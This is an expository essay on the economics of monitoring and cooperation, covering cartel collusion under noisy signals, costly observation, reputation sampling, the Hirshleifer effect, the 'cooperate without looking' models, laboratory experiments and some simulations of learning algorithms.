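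Sannikov and Skrzypacz identify some exceptions. If neither firm has the capacity to produce more than the monopoly output, the firm whose turn it is cannot flood the market, and payments to the idle firm can sustain full collusion. The firms could also sign binding contracts to pay a third party after a bad signal. If those payments had no limit, the firms could come arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit by reserving an enormous penalty for extremely unlikely prices. Any fixed limit on the payments makes collusion impossible again as the period shrinks.

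### How cartels slow themselves down

The lysine cartel's early failure fits this account. When the other members accused Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American producer, of driving the price down, one of its executives answered that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was overproducing, but the other members could not prove it from the price, and lowering the cartel's target price would not have solved this problem. The cartel turned instead to monthly figures for each company, which showed who had sold too much and provided a month's evidence at once. This ended the continuous flow of information and made the cheat identifiable at the same time, so this case doesn't reveal which change mattered more.

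Other cartels have directly limited their members' flexibility to act on new information. Sannikov and Skrzypacz give the example of the American sugar trust, which set strict rules for contracts with customers and secretly investigated suspected cheats.

A regular survey can help even if the firms keep watching prices. Suppose an independent agency measures total output every month, with errors unrelated to those in the price. The firms can ignore the price and base punishments on the survey alone, because they cannot use the price to predict the error in the next survey. In the failed two-week test, by contrast, the first week's price was part of the evidence, so the firms could see from it how the test was going.

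If each firm could see how flexible the other was, both would settle on moderately long periods. But if they could become faster in secret, both would do so, because a firm that expects its rival to collude gains by reacting to prices as they arrive. A firm also gains by choosing to see prices more often, as long as its rival does not know. Because both firms have this incentive, collusion collapses.

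### How far the impossibility extends

The result also covers partnerships in which effort is hidden and profits depend on total effort, under similar assumptions about costs. Some cooperation can still be possible when information is fast and noisy. In 2010, Sannikov and Skrzypacz published a more general analysis of two-player games with frequent moves. They found that players can use information with continuous noise to set payments from one to the other, but not to support punishments that hurt both. For example, if a separate index tracks each player's conduct, each player can pay the other a fine in proportion to how far their own index falls short. The two indices must be sufficiently distinct, since fines become less effective the more closely one player's defection resembles the other's. Sudden events can support both payments and joint punishments if they are bad news.

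The result also depends on the form of the noise. In 2007, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied a game between one long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones. They showed that it matters whether cheating changes how much the signal fluctuates as well as its average. If cheating makes extreme values more common, those values are evidence of cheating, and cooperation can remain efficient. In 2009 they studied signals that add up many small events, such as individual sales. They found that games with very short periods need not behave like the continuous-time model that seems to approximate them, even if the total looks like the same continuous noise.

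These papers assume that players base their behaviour only on public signals. A player who also considered her own past actions might test the other more efficiently by sometimes varying her output and watching how the price responds. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the best-known schemes of this kind still produce too many false alarms when periods are short. They conjecture that no other scheme would succeed, but they do not prove it.

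The limit on incentives in Sugaya and Wolitzky's "Monitoring versus Discounting" helps separate the causes, because it depends on how precise monitoring is relative to how heavily players discount the future. Shortening a period reduces the information it brings and the discounting across it roughly in proportion, so shorter periods do not by themselves make the limit stricter. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a folk theorem showing that the limit is tight when discounting and monitoring precision approach zero together. Cooperation can therefore survive very poor information per period if the players are patient enough and the signals can tell one player's defection from another's. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's duopoly, the signals cannot distinguish which firm defected.

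The same trade-off applies to group size. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, consider groups in which independent noise affects each member's conduct. They measure monitoring by its channel capacity per player, where channel capacity is the most information the signals can carry about what people did. Cooperation is impossible if capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate. If it is large enough, and the signals meet a condition for identifying individual conduct, a folk theorem holds. A group that grows without gathering more information can therefore lose cooperation even if its members remain as patient as before.

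### Flexibility in the laboratory

Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea found in 2012 that reacting quickly helps people cooperate when they can see each other's moves. Their subjects rarely cooperated when they could change their action only once, but the median cooperation rate reached 90 per cent when they could change it almost continuously. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested whether noise reverses this effect.

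Pairs of subjects at Tilburg University acted as firms and chose an output of 3 or 4 units. Each firm's expected profit per period was 2 if both chose 3, and 0 if both chose 4. If they chose differently, the larger producer's expected profit was 4 and the smaller's was −1. Subjects saw the price, which had a random error with a standard deviation of 1.3, but not each other's output. Depending on the treatment, a choice remained fixed for a block of one, two or three periods. The chance that the game continued after each block was 0.90, 0.82 or 0.74 respectively, to match the longer time between choices.

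The experimenters chose these numbers so that, in theory, collusion was possible only with two-period blocks. With blocks of that length, the firms could stop colluding when the average price fell below about 4.76. This would happen 9 per cent of the time if both held back and 40 per cent if one did not. With one-period blocks, the same cutoff would give 17 and 43 per cent, so a low price would be much weaker evidence of cheating. With three-period blocks, the evidence is better still, but a firm can profit from cheating for too long.

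Each of 288 subjects played seven games, with a new partner each time. Half of them could chat with their partner for two minutes before each game.

| Periods between choices | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Periods of unbroken cooperation at the start, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 70% | 2.9 |
| 2 (collusion possible in theory) | 24% | 74% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 23% | 66% | 3.1 |

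Without chat, flexibility had no significant effect. An early analysis of six sessions, *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012), had found that cooperation declined with experience in the one-period and three-period treatments but not in the two-period one. The larger sample did not show this pattern. Failure to cooperate does not refute the theory, which implies only that a collusive equilibrium exists with two-period blocks. Defecting throughout is also an equilibrium, and the subjects may have had no way to agree on the better one.

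The results with chat are closer to the prediction. Unbroken cooperation lasted about twice as long in the two-period treatment as in the others, and both differences were significant in direct comparisons. Average cooperation rates differed significantly only after Bigoni and colleagues adjusted for game length, because games in the two-period treatment happened to last longer. After this adjustment, cooperation was 11 percentage points lower with one-period blocks and 13 points lower with three-period blocks than with two-period blocks. However, the difference in unbroken cooperation between the one-period and two-period treatments was no longer significant after the same adjustment.

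The chats suggest that some subjects understood the danger of reacting too soon. Requests or promises to overlook a low price appeared in 18.5 per cent of chats in the one-period treatment, 9.5 per cent in the two-period treatment and 4.8 per cent in the three-period treatment. In the one- and two-period treatments, cooperation lasted longer when the players had discussed such leniency. The experiment therefore gives some support to the prediction that an intermediate speed is best, at least when players can first agree on a plan. But subjects who could chat cooperated about two-thirds of the time even where no collusive equilibrium existed, so the experiment does not support the claim that cooperation fails at other speeds. Talking also affected cooperation much more than flexibility did.

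Evidence on delayed reports goes against the theory more clearly. Evdokimov and Rahman had 248 students at the University of Minnesota play a prisoner's dilemma with periods of 0.15 seconds. A public signal tended to rise only if both players cooperated. Some pairs watched it continuously, and others saw it only at the end of each 15-second block. In theory, players who based their behaviour only on the signal could average at most 10 points each per period without delay, but more than 14.5 of a possible 15 with it. Yet delay reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 56 per cent. Slowing the game to one period a second had no significant effect.

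Most of the effect of delay came from the first move. Pairs with delayed signals were less likely to start by cooperating, and once Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for opening moves, delay no longer had a significant effect on how much the pairs cooperated. The theoretical case for delay assumes that players already expect each other to follow the best available equilibrium. These students had to form that expectation themselves, and fewer of them began by trusting their partner when feedback was delayed.

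## What happens when players must choose whether to watch each other?

In the games so far, players receive signals automatically. Often, though, a player has to seek out information, for example by auditing a partner's accounts, which takes time or money. If she is certain that her partner will cooperate, she learns nothing by looking, so she has no reason to look. But if she never looks, her partner can defect safely.

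### An inspection game

Suppose a supplier can cheat by delivering poor goods, and the buyer can inspect the delivery. The supplier gains 1 by cheating, but loses 4 if the buyer inspects. Inspecting costs the buyer 0.2, and she recovers 2 if he has cheated. Each decides without knowing what the other has done.

If the supplier never cheated, the buyer would stop inspecting, and he would start to cheat. If he always cheated, she would always inspect, and he would stop. In equilibrium, both players therefore randomize. Let w be the probability that she inspects and c the probability that he cheats. He is indifferent between cheating and being honest when 1 − 4w = 0, so she inspects 25 per cent of the time. She is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when 2c − 0.2 = 0, so he cheats 10 per cent of the time.

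How often each player cheats or inspects depends on the other's payoffs. If the supplier's penalty doubles to 8, the buyer inspects half as often, and the supplier still cheats 10 per cent of the time. If the cost of an inspection falls to 0.1 instead, cheating falls to 5 per cent, even though the buyer still inspects 25 per cent of the time. If an inspection costs more than 2, she never inspects and he always cheats. Cheaper information therefore makes defection rarer here.

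The buyer would do much better if she could commit to an inspection rate. Suppose that poor goods cost her 3 before she recovers anything. In equilibrium she loses an average of 0.3 per delivery, whether she inspects or not. If she committed to inspecting a random 26 per cent of deliveries, and the supplier could verify this, he would never cheat and she would spend only about 0.05 per delivery. If he can't see how often she inspects, he has no reason to believe her promise, because she gains nothing by inspecting a supplier who is already deterred.

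### Giving players a reason to watch

Repetition alone does not remove the difficulty. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004; final version published 2008) considers players who can pay to see exactly what the others have just done. A player who does not pay gets only a noisy private signal, and the others cannot tell whether she paid. Suppose all the players plan to cooperate until they see a defection and then to defect for ever. Everyone is sure the others will cooperate in the first period, so no one pays to watch, and no one would see a defection if there were one.

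Players may have no reason to watch each other even when their actions are unpredictable. In the belief-free equilibria described earlier for private signals, a player may defect after any history, so defecting is always one of her best actions. She can do as well as possible by always defecting, so she will not give up any payoff to learn what the others did. Watching is worthwhile only if her best action depends on what they did, which in the prisoner's dilemma requires that she sometimes strictly prefer to cooperate. But if the others can tell when she has this preference, they know she will cooperate and have no reason to watch her then.

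One solution is to let the players make public announcements. *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2003) proves a folk theorem for this case. Players who are patient enough can come close to full efficiency, however costly it is to watch each other.

In the running example, a simple scheme shows how announcements can give players a reason to watch each other. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and watching reduces a player's payoff by 0.2 a period. The players agree that each will defect at random in a small share x of periods and later give up whatever she gained by defecting. After each period, both announce what they did and what they saw the other do. If their announcements conflict, cooperation ends. A player who has not watched can only guess that the other cooperated, and she is wrong with probability x. Future cooperation is worth about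 16 to her, so she will watch if 16x is at least 0.2, which means x must be at least 1.25 per cent. At δ = 0.99, about 0.1 per cent is enough, because she would lose far more from a wrong guess.

In many settings the players cannot talk, for instance because antitrust law forbids it. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi showed that players can still cooperate if they can pay to see each other's actions exactly, because they can then use those actions as messages. A player who doesn't watch when she should misses a message and no longer knows what the others will do next. Nobody else notices, but she is likely to make a mistake that lowers her payoff.

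Their folk theorem also holds however much watching costs, because patient players need to watch only occasionally. The players in their model can hold a public lottery after acting but before deciding whether to watch. Suppose that in the running example δ is 0.99, each check costs a player 5, and the lottery calls for a check once in 100 periods on average. A player who defects saves 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of losing a future worth more than 180, so she is better off cooperating. The checks cost her an average of only 0.05 a period. The more watching costs, the more patient players must be to cooperate.

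The two theorems differ in what they assume about free information. Miyagawa and colleagues need some free signals, but these can be very weak, as long as each player's action has some effect on what at least one other player sees. Ben-Porath and Kahneman need no free signals because their players can communicate. *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost* needs neither signals nor communication for the prisoner's dilemma, provided that observation costs are small. Cooperation is therefore possible among patient players who can uncover hidden defection at a cost, but these results, like other folk theorems, show only that a cooperative equilibrium exists.

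### Checking a stranger's record

A player who meets a new partner every time cannot punish him later, but she may be able to ask how he treated others. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied a very large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before each game, a player privately sees a random sample of her partner's past actions. A few members follow fixed habits instead of maximising their payoffs, so a bad record is always informative.

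Cooperation can last if a player gains more by defecting on a defector than on a cooperator. If she gains more by defecting on a cooperator, universal defection is the only equilibrium that withstands the presence of such people, however large the samples are.

In the running example, defecting gains 1 whether the other player cooperates or defects. The result does not cover this borderline case, but a small change in the payoffs determines whether cooperation is possible. If the two payments complement each other, so that mutual cooperation yields 2.2 each instead of 2, defecting gains 0.8 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and cooperation is possible. If the payments partly duplicate each other, so that mutual cooperation yields 1.8 each, the gains are 1.2 and 1, and cooperation fails.

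The failure occurs because a defection damages a player's record equally whoever her partner is. If she gains less by defecting on a likely defector, she is more willing to cooperate with him than with someone with a clean record. A person who always defects would therefore receive more cooperation than an honest one and do better.

When defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, players can instead punish bad records. They cooperate if they see no defections in the sample and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some of them defect, and the share who do must leave a player facing such a record indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If everyone defected after seeing one defection, a player would lose so much from having a defection on her record that she would not punish anybody. If no one did, occasional defection would go unpunished. With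 samples of two and the complementary payments above, players must defect about one time in seven after seeing a single defection.

This pattern needs samples of at least two. With a sample of one, cooperation also requires that the gain from defecting on a cooperator not exceed the payoff from mutual cooperation. Heller and Mohlin prove that the pattern is essentially the only way to sustain full cooperation if players respond only to the record they see. If players can also use their own history or the date, other ways may exist. Where defecting on cooperators gains more, the proof rules out only full cooperation.

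Seeing more of each past encounter can help or hurt cooperation. When players also see what their partner's earlier opponents did, cooperation is possible only if a player who defects on a cooperator gains less than half of what the victim loses. The version in which mutual cooperation yields 1.8 meets this condition, because the defector gains 1.2 and the victim loses 2.8, so the extra information restores cooperation in that version.

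Seeing both players' actions in a partner's past games has the opposite effect in a harsher game. Suppose mutual cooperation yields 2, defecting on a cooperator gains the defector 3.5 and lowers the victim's payoff by 6, and defecting on a defector saves 4. Players who see only their partner's own actions can cooperate, but those who also see the other side's actions cannot. Defecting on a cooperator is so tempting that more than half of those who see it must punish it to deter it. As a result, most players who have defected on a cooperator were punishing someone with a bad record, so their defection no longer shows that they are dangerous.

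In the best arrangement that Heller and Mohlin found, players learn what a partner did to cooperators but not what he did to defectors. Cooperation can then last in every prisoner's dilemma, because players can punish a suspected defector without damaging their own records.

### Why a cartel may keep secrets from its members

The lysine cartel collected each member's sales figures to identify cheats, but other cartels have kept members' figures secret from one another. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so that they learned only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. These cartels were plainly illegal, so they can hardly have kept the figures secret to comply with the law.

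Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) argue in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that better information can help a cartel detect cheating and set prices that suit current demand, but that it also shows each firm when cheating would be most profitable. The harm outweighs the benefits when firms agree to stay out of one another's home markets, as European and North American producers of choline chloride did. A firm quickly notices a rival selling in its home market, even without sales reports, and it doesn't need to know about demand elsewhere to set its own price.

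Suppose two colluding firms each have a home market that yields a profit of either 10 or 2 each month, with equal probability. If one invades the other's market, it takes that month's profit there, but collusion then ends and both earn nothing. A firm that cannot see demand in the other market expects to gain 6 by invading. It would lose future home profits worth 6δ/(1 − δ), where δ is its discount factor, so it stays out if δ is at least 1/2. If it could see the other firm's order book, it would wait for a good month and gain 10, so it would stay out only if δ were at least 5/8. When δ is between 1/2 and 5/8, the cartel survives only if the firms cannot see each other's order books.

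In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, the clues come from rivals' past prices and sales, which are informative about demand. They prove that, under their assumptions, more precise information about those prices and sales makes it harder for firms to stay out of one another's markets. This does not contradict Kandori's result that more accurate public signals cannot hurt, because firms cannot make a rival ignore what it has learned privately.

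But privacy is not always best. Sugaya and Wolitzky work through examples in which firms also need information to detect cheating or set prices, and find that the best amount of information rises with the firms' patience and falls as demand becomes more persistent. In related work, they give conditions under which full transparency is best, including for firms that compete in quantities and face linear demand. Their historical evidence is only suggestive, since several cartels combined divided markets with coarse information but the statistical link between the two practices was weak.

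*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) provides closer evidence from a single bidding ring. When it feared defection, the ring hid the planned winning bid from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who knows that the winner will bid 100 can take the contract by bidding 99. If the winner's bid could be anywhere from 90 to 100, that member must bid below 90 to be sure of winning, which means giving up much of the profit. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) extends the idea to an intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm, that decides how much firms learn about demand or costs. The most profitable policy is to disclose the state of the market up to a cutoff and conceal differences above it.

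### When everyone copies the most successful

Information about who is doing well can also spread defection among people who imitate success. Stark and Behrens (2009), in *An Evolutionary Edge of Knowing Less*, imagine 12 farmers living around a lake. Each plays a prisoner's dilemma with his two immediate neighbours. Each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 1 and the other gets nothing. When the farmers die, each son copies whoever earned most among his father and a certain number of his father's neighbours.

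At first everyone cooperates and earns 1.5 from the two games. Then one farmer defects and earns 2. The result depends on how many neighbours the sons can observe:

| Neighbours observed | Defectors in successive generations | Long-run average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 3, 3, 3, … | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 3, 1, … | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1, 7, 3, 0, … | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1, 9, 3, 0, … | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1, 11, 12, 12, … | 0.5 |

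Defectors do badly once their neighbours also defect. Sons who can see far enough notice that farmers surrounded by cooperators earn more, and return to cooperation. Seeing six or eight neighbours is therefore better than seeing two. But when the sons can see ten, all but one of them copy the first defector at once. The remaining cooperator is surrounded by defectors and earns nothing, so the sons have no successful cooperator to copy.

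The harm occurs only when information is nearly complete. Stark and Behrens find that in a community of n farmers, where n is even, defection takes over only if sons observe more than n − 4 of their father's neighbours. With 100 farmers, a son would have to observe at least 98 of the 99 neighbours. The result also depends on everyone copying one generation's winners at the same time, without considering whether the winners' method would still work if others adopted it.

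### Learning algorithms with limited observation

Three simulation studies from 2026 tested how much a learning algorithm must observe to cooperate. Two of them used Q-learning, in which a program estimates from experience how much each action will earn in each situation and usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues ran 20 simulations, each with 30 learners. In every round, each learner chose a partner for a prisoner's dilemma based on the last action it had seen each of the others take. When learners knew only how others had treated them, exploitation was the most common outcome. When one randomly chosen bystander also saw each game, mutual cooperation exceeded 90 per cent after about 17,000 episodes of training. With 50 learners, the rate fell to about 85 per cent, and adding a second bystander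 raised it above 90 again.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, gave 20 learners no information about new partners but let them leave a partner after any round. The learners came to defect at a first meeting and to reciprocate afterwards. A new partner would almost certainly defect at first, so leaving an established one meant a lower payoff, which helped to keep cooperating pairs together. Mutual cooperation settled at about 75 per cent, whereas learners rematched at random every round quickly learned to defect. When learners could follow separate policies for the first, second and later rounds with a partner, cooperation reached only about 60 per cent.

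*Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, by Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, studies a learner outside the game that chooses the rule a population of 100 uses to judge who has a good reputation. The learner sees 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 of the population's interactions before choosing. More observations generally led to more cooperation, though not at every step. Pires and colleagues suggest that the exceptions arise because extra observations can leave the learner more uncertain about the population in a few situations. Choosing the right rule each time then matters more, which makes learning harder. They describe the work as in progress.

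Only Leung and colleagues varied the speed of learning. They changed the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts a learner's estimates, from their usual 0.005 to 0.001 and 0.01. At 0.01, the population settled down sooner, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80 per cent. More learners cooperated unconditionally, which left the population less able to resist defectors. However, the whole population learned at the same rate in each run, so the experiment does not show what happens when one player learns faster than the others. Russell and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.05, and Pires and colleagues varied the number of observations and the training method, but not the speed of learning.

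## Why can learning the stakes early undo an agreement?

A binding contract makes monitoring unnecessary because a party who signs it cannot defect. But a party can refuse to sign, and her decision may depend on what she already knows about her own position.

### A mutual-aid pact

Suppose that next year either Ann or Ben, with equal probability, will be able to help the other by paying 1 to give 3, as in the running example. They can sign a binding pact that requires the helper to pay. Before they know who the helper will be, the pact is worth 1 to each of them, since each has an even chance of receiving 3 or paying 1. If they learn before signing that Ann is the helper, she refuses to sign because she would lose 1. Learning early therefore leaves each of them worse off by 1 on average. The same news does no harm if it arrives after they have signed.

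Vague news doesn't undo the pact either. Suppose a forecast raises Ann's chance of being the helper to 70 per cent. She now expects 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 from the pact, and Ben expects 1.8, so both still sign. Ann refuses only if her chance of being the helper is above 75 per cent.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can destroy insurance in this way, and economists now call the loss the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose two farmers dislike risk and know that only one of them will have a good harvest, but not which one. They both gain by agreeing to share the crop. If a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. The forecast doesn't change the total harvest, but before hearing it, both farmers would have preferred to go without it.

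If Ann turns out to be the helper, Ben can offer her 2 for her help, which leaves each of them with a gain of 1. Early learning therefore ruins their pact only if the person who needs help cannot pay for it at the time, but people often want such a pact because they might be unable to pay. A payment cannot rescue the farmers' agreement, because once they know the harvest, any transfer would benefit one at the other's expense.

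### A secret look

Now suppose that only Ann can find out who the helper will be, and that Ben cannot see whether she has done so. Both then lose the pact, even though a free look would never harm someone deciding alone. If Ben signed, Ann could look and sign only when she would receive help, which is worth 1.5 to her instead of 1. The pact would then take effect only when Ben is the helper, so he would lose 1 half of the time and get nothing otherwise. He therefore refuses to sign. Ann cannot save the pact by promising not to look, because Ben cannot check.

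If Ben can see Ann look at the stakes, the problem disappears. They can agree that the pact is void if either of them looks before signing, so Ann gets 1 if she does not look and 0 if she does. Even without such a term, Ben could refuse to sign if he saw her look.

A secret look can undo the agreement even when it is not fully reliable. If Ann gets a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, she signs whether or not it is favourable, so Ben has no reason to refuse. If the tip is right more than 75 per cent of the time, she signs only when it is favourable. Ben can then infer from her signature that he is probably the helper, so he refuses.

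The pact also depends on the cost of looking. Looking is worth at most 0.5 to Ann, so the pact is safe if it costs more than that. If it costs 0.1, the players can reach an equilibrium in which Ann looks two-thirds of the time and Ben signs 20 per cent of the time. Ann's expected payoff is then 0.2 and Ben's is zero. If looking costs 0.4, Ben signs 80 per cent of the time and Ann's expected payoff rises to 0.8, so she is better off with the higher cost even though she is the one who would bear it.

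A majority vote is less vulnerable to secret learning than a pact that everyone must sign. Suppose 100 people vote on a scheme in which 60 of them, chosen at random, will pay 1 and the other 40 will receive 3. Before anyone knows who will pay, the scheme is worth an average of 0.6 to each person, so everyone has reason to support it. If everyone learns the names before the vote, the 60 who would pay oppose the scheme and it fails. But if only ten people have secretly seen the list, they are too few to block it.

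### Learning before a sale

In *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It*, Pavan and Tirole (2025) study secret learning in a wide class of dealings, including the sale of an asset whose quality the owner can investigate. In a numerical example of their argument, an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. A good asset is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to buyers, and a bad one is worth 2 to its owner and 4 to buyers. Buyers compete, so they pay whatever they expect the asset to be worth to them.

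If buyers think that the owner is ignorant, they pay 7. If they think that she knows the quality, they expect her to keep a good asset, so they pay only 4, the value of a bad one. Her average payoff, before any cost of looking, is then:

| | Buyers think she is ignorant (price 7) | Buyers think she is informed (price 4) |
|---|---|---|
| She does not look | 7 | 5 |
| She looks | 7.5 | 6 |

Looking is worth 0.5 to her in the first case and 1 in the second. Pavan and Tirole call this expectation conformity, meaning that a player gains more from learning when others expect her to learn. If looking costs 0.75, there are two equilibria. In one, she stays ignorant and gets 7. In the other, buyers expect her to look, so she looks and gets 5.25. They call the worse outcome an expectation trap. Making information free would not solve the problem in this example, because she would then always look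 and get 6, which is still less than 7.

Ann's pact differs from this sale in how the other side responds to suspicion. If Ben expects Ann to look, he refuses the pact, so she gains nothing by looking. Buyers who expect the owner to look still make an offer, but a lower one. This gives her more reason to look, because she would lose more by selling a good asset by mistake. The trap also requires gains from trade large enough that an owner who hasn't looked would sell at the price buyers offer her.

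An owner in this position would prefer buyers to think she is too busy to study her asset, and she gains nothing by proving that she has studied it carefully. Pavan and Tirole also find conditions under which a government should subsidise trade more generously when owners can choose what to learn. The subsidy encourages owners to sell and can also discourage them from investigating, which makes buyers less suspicious.

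In a version where the owner can choose exactly what to find out, trade can fail even though nobody learns anything and everyone knows there are gains from trade. Buyers who do not expect an offer would take one as a sign that the owner has secretly discovered a defect. They would then pay so little that she neither investigates nor offers to sell.

### Cooperating without looking

In a lasting relationship, a player may face a fresh temptation each time. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, model this with what they call the envelope game. Each round has four steps:

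1. Chance puts a low temptation in an envelope with probability p, or a high one with probability 1 − p.
2. Player 1 decides whether to open the envelope.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both of her choices, ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, there is another round with probability w.

The payoffs in each round, with numbers added as an example, are these:

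| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | a = 2 | b = 2 |
| She defects when the temptation is low | c₁ = 3 | d = −10 |
| She defects when the temptation is high | c₂ = 13 | d = −10 |

Low temptations are more common, so let p be 0.8. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that pb + (1 − p)d is negative, so Player 2 would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low. With such a partner, he would average −0.4 a round in this example.

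Suppose that Player 1 never looks and always cooperates, and that Player 2 leaves if she looks or defects. If she opened the envelope, she would lose the relationship anyway, so she might as well defect whatever she found. She therefore compares the value of lasting cooperation with the average temptation, and cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂.

If Player 2 punishes only defection, she can look freely and save her defection for a round with a high temptation. To keep her cooperating, the relationship must then be worth at least as much as the largest temptation:

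a/(1 − w) ≥ c₂.

In the example, the average temptation is 5 and the largest is 13. Cooperation requires w to be at least 0.6 without looking and about 0.85 with looking. The cartel members who could not see each other's order books benefited from the same gap between average and extreme temptations.

At w = 0.8, cooperation lasts only if Player 1 does not look. If she doesn't, each player expects 10 from the relationship. If she could look unnoticed and Player 2 stayed, she would defect when the temptation was high and expect about 11.7. But Player 2 would expect to lose by staying, so he would leave after the first round. Expecting that, she would defect at once. She would get 5 on average and he would lose 10, so her ability to look in secret leaves both worse off.

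Hoffman and colleagues argue that Player 2 does better by paying attention if there is even a small chance that Player 1 looks. This is their explanation for why he would punish a look even though he loses nothing when cooperation follows it. To test whether people could arrive at this behaviour without working it out, they simulated two populations, one for each role, in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. For each of 50 values of a, they ran the process for 1,000 generations from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies.

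The populations settled into universal defection, cooperation without looking, or a mixture in which some Player 1s looked and all cooperated. Each outcome was stable only where the matching equilibrium exists. When nobody looks, Player 2s who punish looking do no better than those who punish only defection, so both kinds survive. But cooperation without looking lasts only if enough Player 2s punish looking. In the example at w = 0.8, if fewer than about 22 per cent did, a Player 1 who looked and defected only when the temptation was high would do better than the rest.

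### One meeting instead of many

In the equilibrium without looking, Player 2 leaves a partner who has looked because he expects her to defect from then on. This is a weakness because, in reality, someone who looks will probably cooperate when the temptation is low. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) avoids this problem in a version with a single meeting. Player 1 first decides whether to look. Player 2 sees whether she has looked and can then leave, which gives both players a payoff of 0. If he stays, she cooperates or defects. When the temptation is low, cooperating is now in her own interest.

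In their simulations, mutual benefit from cooperation is 4 each. Defecting gives Player 1 only 1 when the temptation is low and 5 when it is high, and a defection in the high case costs Player 2 10. The outcome depends on p, the chance of a low temptation:

| Chance of a low temptation (p) | What the players do | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Player 2 leaves | 0 | 0 |
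| 0.4 | Player 1 does not look and always cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | Player 1 looks and cooperates only if the temptation is low | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Let d₂ be Player 2's payoff when Player 1 gives in to a high temptation. Cooperation without looking is the outcome when

(c₂ − a)/(c₂ − c₁) ≤ p < −d₂/(b − d₂),

which here means from 0.25 up to about 0.71. Below that range, Player 1 would defect even without looking. Above it, Player 2 still expects to gain from a partner who has looked, so he cannot credibly threaten to leave. He then does worse at p = 0.8 than at p = 0.4, although dangerous temptations are rarer. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 players who imitated successful members of their own population, and the players learned the behaviour in the table.

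The result at p = 0.4 again depends on Player 2 being able to see whether Player 1 looks. If he could not, Player 1 would look, because looking would raise her payoff from 4 to 4.6 if he stayed. Player 2 would then expect to lose 4.4 by staying, so he would leave and both would get nothing.

Both models therefore assume that people cannot look secretly. Hoffman and colleagues argue that this is often realistic, because people give themselves away by hesitating or asking questions. A colleague who asks how long a paper is before agreeing to proofread it is obviously weighing the effort. The assumption is weaker where people can learn the stakes privately, as Ann could.

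### Do people choose not to know?

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people avoid information when others can see them do so. The information was the other player's move rather than the stakes, but the reason to avoid it was similar. Pairs of subjects at the University of Copenhagen divided 100 points. Player A demanded a share, then Player B did, and both got nothing if the demands exceeded 100. If B sees A's demand first, A can demand nearly everything, and B can only accept the remainder or leave both with nothing. If A knows that B will not see the demand, an equal split is the natural outcome.

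In one treatment, B chose in advance whether to see A's demand, and A knew what B had chosen. In another, B made the same choice but A did not learn it. The 254 subjects, who also included groups in two comparison treatments, played 15 periods with changing partners. Their average demands and earnings were as follows:

| | A's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knows that B will not see the demand | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
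| A knows that B will see it | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| A does not know, and B does not see it | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| A does not know, and B sees it | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

When A could observe the choice, B avoided the information 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent when A could not. B players who openly avoided it earned about 15 points more than those who looked, and this did not reduce A's average earnings, because B players who saw a greedy demand often rejected it. The comparison is imperfect because subjects chose for themselves whether to look, but B players earned only 34.6 points when they always had to see the demand.

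Subjects took time to learn that avoiding the information could benefit them. Fewer than 40 per cent of B players avoided it at first, but more than 85 per cent did towards the end. When the choice whether to look was hidden, most looked from the start, which was the right choice in that case. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), an earlier account of the experiment, suggests that people start out believing that information is good and have to unlearn this.

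Other experiments are closer to the envelope game. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found that people were less likely to check the cost of helping, and were quicker to decide to help, when others could observe how they decided. Those who helped without checking were also more trustworthy.

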